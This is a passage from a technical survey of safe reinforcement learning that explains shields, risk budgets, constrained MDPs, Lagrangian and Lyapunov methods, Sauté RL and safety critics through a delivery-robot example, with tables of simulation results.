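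With a limit of 0.05, the delivery robot has an allowance of 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. Suppose it takes the shortcut with probability 0.375 and otherwise takes the detour and proceeds, which is the policy that earns the most reward under this limit. Its total risk is 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0.02 = 0.05. The tally develops as follows:

- At the dock, the choice adds 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0 = 0.0375. The detour adds nothing because the robot could still avoid all risk afterwards.
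- In the corridor, which the robot reaches with probability 0.625, "proceed" adds 0.625 × 0.02 = 0.0125. The tally is now exactly 0.05, and the shield lets the choice through.

The optimistic shield is strongly permissive, so it never interferes with a policy within the limit. However, it can greatly worsen the performance of a policy just above the limit. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability 0.4, its total risk is 0.052. The shield allows the choice at the dock but replaces "proceed" with "return". If the robot keeps making the same proposals, it then moves between dock and corridor forever, and its probability of delivering falls from about 0.95 to 0.36. A robot that learns to propose "proceed" with probability 5/6 and "return" otherwise stays within the allowance.

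The shield can also miss a policy that breaks the limit. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the dock. On heads it takes the detour and proceeds, and on tails it waits one step and then takes the shortcut. The tally is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 after heads and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 after tails, so the shield never intervenes. But the robot falls with probability 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. The shield guarantees only that the choices in any single run are compatible with some policy that respects the limit.

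The pessimistic shield measures how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous policy. In its tally, the bracket becomes V_max(sₖ) − Q_max(sₖ, dₖ), where V_max is the highest probability of failure under any policy and Q_max is the average of V_max over the next states. The agent may make risky choices only if the tally is at least V_max(s₀) − ν.

For the delivery robot, V_max is 0.1 at the dock and also in the corridor, since the robot could return and take the shortcut. The tally must therefore reach 0.05. The mixed choice at the dock adds nothing, because both the shortcut and the detour could still lead to a risk of 0.1, so the shield removes the shortcut and leaves the detour. In the corridor, "proceed" lowers the worst-case risk from 0.1 to 0.02. This adds 0.08 to the tally, and the shield allows it. The robot's final risk is 0.02, well within the limit, but it cannot use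 the more rewarding mixture.

The pessimistic shield is strongly safe, but it may interfere with a safe policy as long as the observed choices are compatible with an unsafe one. In the hall with two doors, it blocks the jump in each corridor because it assumes that the robot would have jumped in the other one too.

### Saturated shields

A shield does not have to block both jumps. It could always allow the jump on the left and never the one on the right, or the other way round. It could also allow a jump with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, for any p. The worst policy it allows then falls with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. These shields are all strongly safe, and none could allow another policy without losing that property. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated.

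Every MDP has a saturated shield for every limit on the probability of harm. In general, the proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it doesn't provide a method for finding one. There are usually many saturated shields, and they allow different policies, so a designer has to decide where the agent may use up the permitted risk.

An algorithm can build up a shield's permissions from a log of the agent's behaviour. It starts with a strict shield and goes through the recorded situations and proposals one by one. For each, it computes the highest failure probability of any policy that the shield would allow if it also permitted this proposal. It adds the permission only if that probability is within the limit, so the shield is strongly safe at every stage. The order of the log matters because permitting a risky action with no benefit early on can use up the allowed risk that a useful action would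 have needed later.

An online version starts without a log and adds permissions after each episode. It blocks a new risky proposal the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. Adding permissions during an episode would be unsafe, even if each addition passed the test. In the hall, the program would allow the left jump whenever the left door opened and the right jump whenever the right door opened, so the robot would always fall.

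### How the shields compare in simulation

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a corridor grid with 15 states, a power-management problem with 797, and two drone delivery grids with 1,859 and about 87,000. In the power-management problem, the agent tries to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. Each model has a policy that avoids all risk. The table covers agents trained only for reward. In each shield's column, the first figure is the probability of failure, and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

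| Model | Limit | Risk without shield | Strict shield | Additive threshold | Optimistic shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.101; 21% | 0.100; 20% |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.161; 100% | 0.047; 84% |
| Small drone grid | 0.05 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.001; 21% | 0.234; 81% | 0.049; 25% |
| Large drone grid | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.586; 97% | 0.197; 73% |

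The original threshold shield behaved exactly like the strict one in all four models, as it does for the delivery robot, and the pessimistic shield was hardly more permissive. The additive threshold often either had little effect or behaved almost like a strict shield. It did well on the large drone grid, where it allowed more than the online shield and happened to stay within the limit. In the power-management problem it allowed every action, even at a limit of 0.01.

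The optimistic shield also performed poorly in experiments. On the large drone grid, with a limit of 0.01, an agent choosing actions at random under this shield failed with probability 0.785. The true figures may be worse, because Heck and colleagues measured the optimistic and online shields in simulated episodes of 50 steps, but calculated the risk for the other shields exactly. In the power-management problem, the optimistic shield allowed practically every choice, yet the measured risk was 0.161 rather than 0.479, probably because many failures would have come after the simulation ended. The online shield's safety does not depend on these measurements, because Heck and colleagues prove it.

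Shields built from complete histories are useful only if the agent repeats the same histories. On the small drone grid with a limit of 0.2, a shield built from a million steps of a random agent allowed 72% of choices, the same as the strict shield. A memoryless version, which permits choices in a state regardless of how the agent got there, allowed 81% at a risk of only 0.027. But for the reward-seeking agent on the large drone grid, the memoryless version allowed 16% of choices, the same as the strict shield, while the version with complete histories allowed 74%.

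On a single processor core, the strict shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 queries per second, including simulation time. The optimistic shield handled 1,500 to 2,400 and the online shield 700 to 1,800. The strict and optimistic shields each added at most about 11 megabytes of memory, compared with 72 to 432 for the online shield. Longer episodes slow the online shield down because it compares longer histories. On the small drone grid, its speed fell from 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes, which is still fast enough for many machines.

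### Making the agent declare its risk

Another approach is to make the agent specify how it will use its allowed risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds a risk budget q to the state. The budget is the highest probability of failure allowed from the current step onward, and it starts at the limit p.

At every step, the agent chooses a distribution over actions and also assigns a budget to each state that might come next. Two rules apply:

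- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current budget.
- No state receives a budget below its minimal hitting probability, so a forbidden state always needs a budget of 1.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with a budget of 0.05. It assigns budgets of 1 to the stairs, 0 to the target and 0.02 to the corridor. The shortcut then requires a budget of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and the detour requires 0.02. The robot can take the shortcut with probability 0.375 and the detour otherwise, because 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0.02 = 0.05. If it reaches the corridor, its budget of 0.02 is just enough to proceed.

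It could also assign the corridor a budget of 0 and take the shortcut half the time. But it then couldn't proceed from the corridor, so it would deliver with probability at most 0.45. The first rule blocks the coin-tossing robot that got past the optimistic shield. After heads, the robot needs a budget of 0.02, which leaves at most 0.08 for tails, and the shortcut requires 0.1.

Induction on the number of steps shows that the rules keep the probability of ever failing at or below the initial budget p. Over zero steps, a run has failed only if it starts in a forbidden state, where the budget is 1. Suppose that in every state the budget is at least the risk, meaning the probability of failing, over n steps. The risk over n + 1 steps is the average of the next states' risks over n steps. That is at most the average of their budgets, which is at most the current budget. The bound therefore holds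 for every n, and letting n grow extends it to the probability of ever failing.

The minimal hitting probability is usually known only approximately. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require an upper bound on it that passes the one-step test for certifying bounds on risk. Passing this test also ensures that the agent always has a permitted choice. An underestimate, such as the one ordinary iteration from 0 produces, could lead the agent to accept a budget that no policy can keep.

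### What the budgets guarantee in training

The safety proof applies to every memoryless policy in the enlarged MDP, however badly trained, so the agent stays within the limit from its first episode. The limit applies to each episode separately, so a limit of 0.01 still permits an average of ten failures in 1,000 training episodes.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the enlarged MDP has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic, although each of its augmented actions can contain a mixture of ordinary actions. With exact minimal probabilities, this policy achieves as much reward as the best safe policy in the original MDP, even if that policy depends on the whole history. With approximate values, its reward approaches the optimum as the approximation improves, if some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. These results don't ensure that a neural network will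 find the optimal policy, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on finding it.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the agent now supplies the missing information. In the hall with two doors, a robot with a budget of 0.5 has to divide it before a door opens. A robot that wants to jump only on the left assigns 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right, and one that wants to jump only on the right does the opposite. A robot that wants to jump in both would need a budget of 1. The theorem rules out a shield that tells these robots apart from the run and the proposed action alone.

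However, the designer can no longer put the shield around an arbitrary existing agent. An agent that proposes only actions must also learn to assign budgets, or someone must add a component that does. The larger state and action spaces can also slow learning.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. In one, an agent had to cross a bridge over lava, where the direct route was too risky. The largest was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states in its safety model alone. They ran PPO, a common policy-learning algorithm, with and without the shield, and compared it with two methods designed to limit expected cost, PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training. It learned somewhat more slowly than the unshielded agent, and much more slowly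 on the bridge, but it earned more reward than agents trained with either cost-limiting method in every task. Those agents did learn to stay within the limit, but they had to learn the dangers by experience, while the shield's designers supplied exact probabilities. The results therefore reflect the value of a correct model as well as the method.

This dependence on exact probabilities is a serious limitation. If the shortcut's true risk were 0.15 instead of 0.1, the robot with the divided budget would fall with probability 0.069, and the shield would not detect the error. A strict shield would be unaffected, because it doesn't use the probabilities. Where no model is available, a learned critic can supply the risk estimates, but with different guarantees.

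### Limits within limits

A cap on the total probability of failure does not distinguish between the ways the risk can arise. Suppose one robot takes a single step with a 0.05 probability of falling. Another has a 0.1 probability of reaching an icy landing, where it falls half the time. Both fall with probability 0.05, but an owner may object more to the second robot because it sometimes reaches a state where a person ought to take over.

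*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli) extends risk budgets to specifications that contain one probability requirement inside another. For example, the owner could require that, with probability at least 0.95, the robot always stays in states from which it avoids the stairs with probability at least 0.6. The robot with the single risky step meets this requirement exactly. The robot that may reach the icy landing doesn't, because it gets there with probability 0.1 and its chance of avoiding the stairs from there is only 0.5.

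The SC² algorithm adds a promised probability to the state for each such requirement, inner and outer. The agent chooses new promised probabilities for every action and next state, and the current one may not exceed the average of the new ones unless the requirement is already met. Before training, SC² computes which combinations of promised probabilities some policy can meet from each state. If the neural network's output is outside the permitted set, SC² mixes it with a known safe choice until the result is permitted.

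For this larger class of specifications, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an optimal policy of the enlarged MDP satisfies the specification and obtains as much reward as any other policy that satisfies it. A separate theorem covers training, when the network chooses at random among permitted options. This exploration changes the agent's own probabilities, which the inner requirement refers to, but every promise still holds for the mixture.

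The specifications can require the agent to stay safe until it reaches a target, but they can't require it to reach the target, so the reward still has to encourage that.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran SC² on a data-buffer task, a grid with bombs, and two sizes of Pac-Man. They required the agent to remain in states with a safety probability of at least 0.6, once with an outer probability of 0.5 and once with 0.9. They report only the rewards, arguing that safety holds by construction. The experiments show that an agent can learn under such a specification, but do not independently check the safety of the implementation.

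## Limits on expected cost and on the probability of harm

Most research on safe reinforcement learning limits expected cost instead of the probability of entering a forbidden set. Expected cost also covers harms of different sizes, such as scuffed paint and a broken axle. The usual model is the constrained MDP (CMDP), which Eitan Altman treated at length in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It adds a cost Cₜ to each step t and a limit d on the expected total:

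J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ d

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that meet the limit. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit.

### When expected cost equals the probability of harm

Suppose entering the forbidden set costs 1, everything else costs 0, there is no discounting, and the run ends at the target or in the forbidden set. Every run then costs either 0 or 1, so the expected cost equals the safety function, and limiting it to 0.05 is equivalent to requiring the starting state to be 0.05-safe.

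Discounting breaks this equality because it gives less weight to later harm. With γ = 0.9, a delivery robot that waits at the dock for seven steps and then takes the shortcut has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.048. It meets the limit of 0.05 but still falls with probability 0.1.

When a cost can recur within a run, the expected cost can exceed the probability of harm. If a fallen robot lies at the foot of the stairs for 20 steps and each step has a cost of 1, the detour has an expected cost of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, although the probability of a fall is still 0.02. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* avoids this by adding a flag to the state. The flag starts at 1 and drops to 0 after the first harm, and the cost is multiplied by it, so each run incurs the cost at most once.

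A limit on expected cost also doesn't restrict how the cost is distributed across episodes. A limit of 1 permits a cost of 1 in every episode, but also a cost of 100 in one episode in a hundred and none in the others. The limit does give some protection against large losses. If costs are never negative and there is no discounting, a limit of d means that the probability of a total cost of c or more is at most d/c. With a limit of 1, a total of 100 or more can therefore occur in at most one episode in a hundred on average. An owner who can't accept even one such episode needs a different constraint.

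### The fastest policy with a risk of at most 0.05

Suppose the delivery robot should finish in as few steps as possible on average, with at most a 0.05 probability of harm. The shortcut takes one step and the detour followed by "proceed" takes two, so the robot should take the shortcut as often as the limit allows, which is again with probability 0.375. It then takes 2 − 0.375 = 1.625 steps on average. Without randomizing, it needs at least two steps to stay within the limit.

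For larger problems, one can find such policies by linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The variables are the expected numbers of times that the robot takes each action in each state. For this robot, they must satisfy three conditions:

- At the dock, shortcuts + detours = 1 + returns, because the robot starts there once and leaves as often as it arrives.
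- In the corridor, proceeds + returns = detours.
- The risk, 0.1 × shortcuts + 0.02 × proceeds, is at most 0.05.

The program minimises the sum of all the action counts. The solution has 0.375 shortcuts, 0.625 detours and 0.625 proceeds, which again makes 1.625 steps. Dividing each count by the total for its state gives the policy.

The linear program also shows how much randomness the robot needs. If the program has a solution, it has one with no more non-zero variables than conditions, and here there are three conditions. Each of the two states needs at least one non-zero variable, so the robot has to randomise in at most one state. Each further limit can require one more random choice.

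### Lagrange multipliers

Linear programming requires a known model and a manageable number of states. Learning agents more often use a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price on risk that the algorithm adjusts during training. If V_π is the expected number of steps and f_π the safety function, both from the starting state, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V_π + λ(f_π − p)

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary MDP with a penalty of λ for a fall, so any standard algorithm can minimise it. With p = 0.05, the shortcut scores 1 + 0.05λ and the detour 2 − 0.03λ. The lower of the two scores is largest at λ = 12.5, where both are 1.625. The best policy also needs 1.625 steps, so the problem has no duality gap. The multiplier is the shadow price of the limit, so raising the limit by 0.01 when it is near 0.05 reduces the number of steps by 0.125.

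A common way to find λ without a model is to raise it while the risk exceeds the limit and lower it otherwise:

λ ← max{0, λ + α(f_π − p)}

If the robot switches to the best policy for the current λ after every update, λ rises by 0.05α in each round with the shortcut and falls by 0.03α in each round with the detour. λ can stay near 12.5 only if the robot takes the shortcut in three rounds out of eight. Averaged over the rounds, this is the optimal mixture, but in each shortcut round the robot runs twice the permitted risk. A neural network changes more gradually and may settle on a mixture. Even then, only the policy at convergence is guaranteed to meet the limit, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Starting with a high λ keeps early policies cautious, but in their tests it could greatly reduce the reward.

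### Why the p-safe problem has no duality gap

Wisniewski and Bujorianu set out to prove that minimising cost under a limit on the safety function never leaves a duality gap. They start from the fact that, for a fixed λ, the total of steps and penalties is the value function of an ordinary MDP. That value is the largest function l for which l(s) is at most the one-step cost of any action plus the average of l over the next states. The dual problem is then to maximise l − pλ under these inequalities, which for the robot are:

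l(D) ≤ 1 + 0.1λ, l(D) ≤ 1 + l(C), l(C) ≤ 1 + 0.02λ

The inequalities for waiting and returning hold automatically here. The maximum is at λ = 12.5, l(C) = 1.25 and l(D) = 2.25, and its value is again 2.25 − 0.05 × 12.5 = 1.625.

The published proof is flawed because it uses a separate multiplier for each state and moves these multipliers through the occupation operator N, which is valid in general only if the multipliers are all equal. The result can still be proved for a single starting state with a single multiplier, because the dual problem above is then the linear-programming dual of the problem with action counts, and a linear program and its dual have the same optimum. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives this argument for discounted CMDPs.

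### Where Bellman's principle fails

In an ordinary MDP, the best policy from the start is also the best policy from every state it leads to. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and dynamic programming depends on it. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe, 2023) discusses Haviv's 1996 counterexample for constrained problems.

From state i, the process moves with probability 0.5 to a branch with a 0.2 risk of harm, and otherwise to state j. In j, the agent chooses between action a, with a cost of 20 and a risk of 0.05, and action b, with a cost of 10 and a risk of 0.1. The limit on risk is 0.125.

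| Starting state | Risk with a | Risk with b | Best choice in j |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 | a |
| j | 0.05 | 0.1 | b |

The best action in j therefore depends on where the agent started. An agent that started in i must be careful in j because of a branch it can no longer enter.

As a remedy, Misra and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the policy, which minimises the Lagrangian, and a multiplier for each state, which maximises it. Solving the game state by state gives action b in j, and the policy from i then uses b there as well. This restores Bellman's principle, and they argue that it makes sense to disregard the other branch once the agent is in j. But an agent that starts in i now causes harm with probability 0.15, above the limit. The remedy solves a different problem from the one the owner posed, because its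 calculation for i counts only the 0.1 from the first branch against the limit and gives j a separate limit.

They reject changing the limit as the agent moves, because they hold that a safety guarantee should not depend on earlier outcomes. However, the risk budgets of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues change the limit in this way and keep the original guarantee. An agent that starts in i with a budget of 0.125 has to assign 0.2 to the first branch, which leaves 0.05 for j and rules out b. An agent that starts in j has the full 0.125 and may use b. Once the budget is part of the state, j with 0.05 and j with 0.125 are different states, and Bellman's principle holds again.

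### When a memoryless policy is enough

The most important recent theory concerns when memoryless policies are good enough. They always are in a CMDP with discounting, but Omidi and colleagues proved that they can fall far short without it. The shortfall can appear as a duality gap. In the example with the closed corridor, the best memoryless policy never delivers, but the Lagrangian method applied to memoryless policies still calculates a delivery probability of 0.81, so the gap is 0.81.

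Omidi and colleagues also show that a policy can close such a gap without a full record of the past. For a history-dependent policy, there is another policy that depends only on the current state and the time and gives the same probabilities of states and actions at every step. The robot needs only a clock. It takes the shortcut with probability 0.9 on the first step and waits on every later one.

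*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves that there is no duality gap for some tasks that never end, where the limit applies to the average cost per step. The proof covers MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. In these MDPs, memoryless policies produce every corner and every interior point of the set of possible long-run action frequencies. They may miss some points on its boundary, but this doesn't affect the result because a linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner. The theorem doesn't cover the delivery robot, which can't leave the target or the foot of the stairs.

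*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that a duality gap may also exist when the model is uncertain and a policy has to meet the limit under every model in a given set. A Lagrangian method can then miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

### Staying near the limit during training

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, aims to keep every policy during training close to the limit. It changes the policy in small steps. Before each step, it predicts the cost of a candidate policy π′ from data that the current policy π has collected:

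predicted cost = J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

The advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s instead of following π. The average uses the states that π visits and the actions that π′ would choose. CPO picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is at most d and whose average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the current policy is at most δ.

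The prediction is slightly wrong because π′ will visit other states than π. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting violation:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07. The theorem explains why small steps help, but its bound is too loose to be useful for most tasks.

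The practical algorithm also approximates the exact update and estimates everything from samples. If a policy breaks the limit, the next update may be used only to reduce cost. As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues supplement the cost with a learned prediction of whether the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. In their simulations, CPO stayed close to the limit while a Lagrangian method repeatedly overshot it.

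In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) account for the sampling error by calculating how many episodes the agent must collect before an update so that a safe policy leads to another safe policy with at least a chosen probability. An operator can then stop training at any time and still have a policy that is probably safe. The guarantee covers one update at a time, so the chance of at least one unsafe policy can grow over a long training run.

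Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study agents that must estimate unknown limits. Their bounds on lost reward and total violation both grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. After a hundred times as many episodes, the bound on total violation is about ten times as large, and the bound on the average violation per episode is about a tenth as large. They add up violations with their signs, so cautious episodes can offset harmful ones.

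### Lyapunov functions

The method of Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a policy that already meets the limit and keeps every later policy within it. It turns the limit on the total into a separate condition for each state. For this it uses a Lyapunov function L, an upper bound on future cost that satisfies

expected cost of the next step + expected L of the next state ≤ L(s)

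By the same reasoning as in the one-step test for upper bounds on the safety function, a policy that satisfies this condition in every state has an expected total cost of at most L(s) from state s. The policy therefore meets the cost limit d if L is at most d in the initial state.

A simple way to construct L is to take the current policy's expected cost and spread the unused part of the limit evenly over its expected steps. Suppose the delivery robot starts with the detour followed by "proceed". Its risk is 0.02, so 0.03 of the limit is unused, or 0.015 for each of two steps. This gives L(D) = 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 and L(C) = 0.02 + 0.015 = 0.035. At the dock, the robot may now take the shortcut with probability x if 0.1x + 0.035(1 − x) ≤ 0.05, which allows x up to 0.231. It adopts this policy, computes a new L and repeats the procedure:

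| Round | Probability of the shortcut | Risk | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.020 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.038 | 1.769 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.046 | 1.680 |
| 3 | 0.354 | 0.048 | 1.646 |
| In the limit | 0.375 | 0.050 | 1.625 |

Every policy in the table is within the limit, whereas the Lagrangian robot exceeded it in three of eight rounds. Chow and colleagues prove that each round keeps the policy feasible and never worsens its performance. They guarantee an optimal result only if the current policy is already close enough to an optimal one, which is hard to check without knowing the optimum.

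When neural networks estimate the costs, the safety proof holds only as far as those estimates are correct. The agent must also start from a safe policy. If none is known, the agent has to find one first, and the method offers no protection during that search.

*Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* applies the idea to the probability of harm, using the flag that counts harm once. The goal is to find all the states from which the agent can keep this probability at or below α. Every state that was safe under the old policy must remain safe under the new one, so the set of known safe states cannot shrink.

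A very cautious agent rarely visits the edge of this set and learns little about what lies beyond it. The method therefore collects data with a second policy, the riskiest one that the Lyapunov condition permits. For example, if an agent knows that three positions in a row are safe and knows nothing about the fourth, it can step towards the fourth with probability α. Even if that step always ends in harm, the total risk is at most α. This guarantee assumes that the estimated probabilities are exact. The neural-network version also replaces the strict condition with a Lagrangian penalty and adds discounting, so it lacks the guarantee. On a simulated robot arm, it wrongly labelled about 4% of all states as safe, compared with 7% for ordinary learning.

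### A limit on every run

All of these methods limit an average. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, limit the actual total cost of every run. They add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d, and after each step the algorithm subtracts the cost just incurred:

z′ = (z − cost) / γ

Dividing by γ accounts for discounting. Once z is negative, every further step gets an infinitely bad task score, so a policy with a finite expected score exceeds the budget with probability 0. The policy takes the remaining budget as an input, so it can take fewer risks as the budget runs out. Bellman's equation holds in the enlarged MDP, and any ordinary learning algorithm can be used because only the environment changes.

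Sootla and colleagues use a simulated double pendulum to illustrate the problem with averages. CPO and a Lagrangian method met the limit on average by favouring performance from some starting positions and safety from others, but many individual runs exceeded it.

A limit on every run, however, is too coarse for rare accidents. In the earlier example with repair costs, the detour meets an average limit of 20 euros. But one detour in fifty ends in a fall and costs 505 euros, so Sauté RL rules it out and the robot stays at the dock. If a fall costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, any budget below 1 forbids all risk, and without discounting a budget of 1 or more permits the shortcut every time, so no budget can limit the probability of a fall to 0.05. The method suits harms that build up gradually, such as wear or overheating, because the agent can observe the remaining budget and respond as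 it shrinks.

In practice, a finite penalty n replaces the infinite one, which brings back the trade-off between harm and reward. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again, probably for numerical reasons. In several tasks, no test run went over budget, and Sootla and colleagues describe these policies as safe with probability 1. However, they tested 100 runs for each of five training seeds, and a policy with a true violation rate of about 0.6% could still complete all 500 runs without a violation. Sauté RL also does nothing to prevent violations during training, since the agent learns about the penalty by going over budget.

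## Safety critics learned from cost signals

A safety critic is a function, learned from cost signals, that takes a state and an action and predicts either the expected future cost or the probability of failure. Constrained policy optimisation uses such cost estimates to update a policy. The algorithms below also use the critic while the agent runs to reject individual actions, much as a shield does. They need no model of the environment, only a signal that is 1 when a failure has occurred and 0 otherwise.

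### A temporal-difference target for failure

Let c(s) be 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a failure ends the run. The critic for a policy π satisfies

Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ × average of Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π chooses there. For a single recorded transition, the temporal-difference target is c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ Q(s′, a′), and training moves the critic's output towards it. As Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, point out, with γ = 1 the score is the probability that the run ever fails.

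Suppose the delivery robot's estimate for "proceed" is 0.05, the step size is 0.1 and γ = 1. A safe delivery gives a target of 0 and lowers the estimate to 0.045, while a fall gives a target of 1 and raises it to 0.145. The true value is 0.02, so the estimate decreases gradually over many safe deliveries and rises sharply after each rare fall, and it settles only if the step size shrinks.

### Three algorithms from 2020

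*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains the critic before the agent starts its real task. The agent first practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator. The critic learns from runs of a masked policy, which never takes an action whose critic score is above a threshold ε. On the real task, the algorithm draws several candidate actions from the policy, discards those with scores above ε and picks among the rest. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the lowest score. An extra term in the training objective trains the policy to propose actions within the threshold.

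In simulation, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to walk at 0.4. It fell in about 5% of cases while learning, and an agent without a critic fell about three times as often. In a task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in 1% of cases. A threshold of 0.05 made it walk around the lava, and 0.2 made it cross the bridge. A simulated hand turning a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method, but an unconstrained agent became better at the task.

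Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the discounted failure probability stays at or below ε throughout training on the real task. The proof relies on four assumptions that they do not impose in the experiments. The critic must be exact, the practice data must cover every state and action the agent meets later, and the agent must be able to move from any safe state to another safe state. Finally, any step that can lead directly to a failure must do so with a probability above ε.

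Without the last assumption, which seems odd because it excludes small risks, an exact critic may not exist. Suppose a robot can either leave safely or fetch extra parcels from beside the stairs as often as it likes, with a 0.04 chance of falling each time. It prefers fetching, and ε is 0.05. If the mask permits fetching, the robot fetches until it falls, so the score is 1 and the mask should forbid it. If the mask forbids fetching, a robot that fetched once would then leave, so the score is 0.04 and the mask should permit it.

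Thananjeyan and colleagues' algorithm, Recovery RL, uses two policies. The task policy learns only to maximise reward, and the recovery policy learns to minimise the critic's score. At each step the task policy proposes an action. The agent carries out that action if the critic's score for it is at most the threshold, and otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action. Both the critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded transitions that include failures. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues produced these transitions by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle.

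In Recovery RL, when the recovery policy steps in, the task policy still learns from the result as if its own proposed action had caused it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead recommends crediting the action that the agent carried out. But when a robot arm had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours, Recovery RL rarely succeeded without relabelling the executed action as the task policy's proposal. Without this relabelling, the task policy never learns what its rejected proposals lead to, so it keeps making them. A policy trained with relabelling is not meant to be safe without the recovery policy.

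Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by the ratio of successes to failures during training, after adding 1 to both counts. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot that steered around obstacles using camera images, it was 3 times as high, with three runs per method. The ratio exaggerates small differences because a first failure halves it. The comparison is otherwise fair, because every competing method that used a critic received the same pre-trained one, so the advantage came from how Recovery RL used it. In most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when failures occurred, which suggests that the critic had often detected the danger but the recovery policy took over too late or chose the wrong actions.

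The third algorithm deliberately makes the critic err on the high side. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, add a term to the usual training loss:

loss = ½ (temporal-difference error)² + α [average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's own actions]

Minimising the second term raises the scores of actions that the current policy favours and lowers the scores of actions in the data. An action that the policy favours but has rarely tried therefore gets an inflated score. While collecting data, the agent draws actions repeatedly until it finds some that pass a threshold, which depends on the permitted failure probability χ:

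ε = (1 − γ)(χ − failure rate in the previous round)

If χ is 0.03, the previous failure rate was 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the threshold is only 0.0002. If the previous failure rate exceeded χ, the threshold is negative and no action passes, so the agent takes the action with the lowest score.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the failure probability of each new policy. It is similar to the bound for constrained policy optimisation, but adds a term for sampling error and subtracts Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's average overestimate. With γ = 0.99 and the step size used earlier for constrained policy optimisation, Δ would have to be about 14 times the new policy's largest average cost advantage to cancel the error from changing the policy. This explains why overestimation helps, but in practice the bound guarantees little about a particular failure rate.

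In five simulated robot tasks with a limit of 0.03, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar reward. Constrained policy optimisation also got close to zero failures, but much later in training. Even with a limit of 0, the new method failed quite a few times at the start, because the untrained critic was inaccurate.

### Whose risk the critic predicts

The probability that an action leads to failure depends partly on what the agent does next. The table shows undiscounted scores for the delivery robot under three policies it could follow after the action. The random policy chooses each available action with equal probability.

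| Action | Then the safest policy | Then the task policy (detour, proceed) | Then the random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Detour | 0 | 0.02 | 0.047 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.02 | 0.073 |
| Proceed | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Return | 0 | 0.02 | 0.073 |

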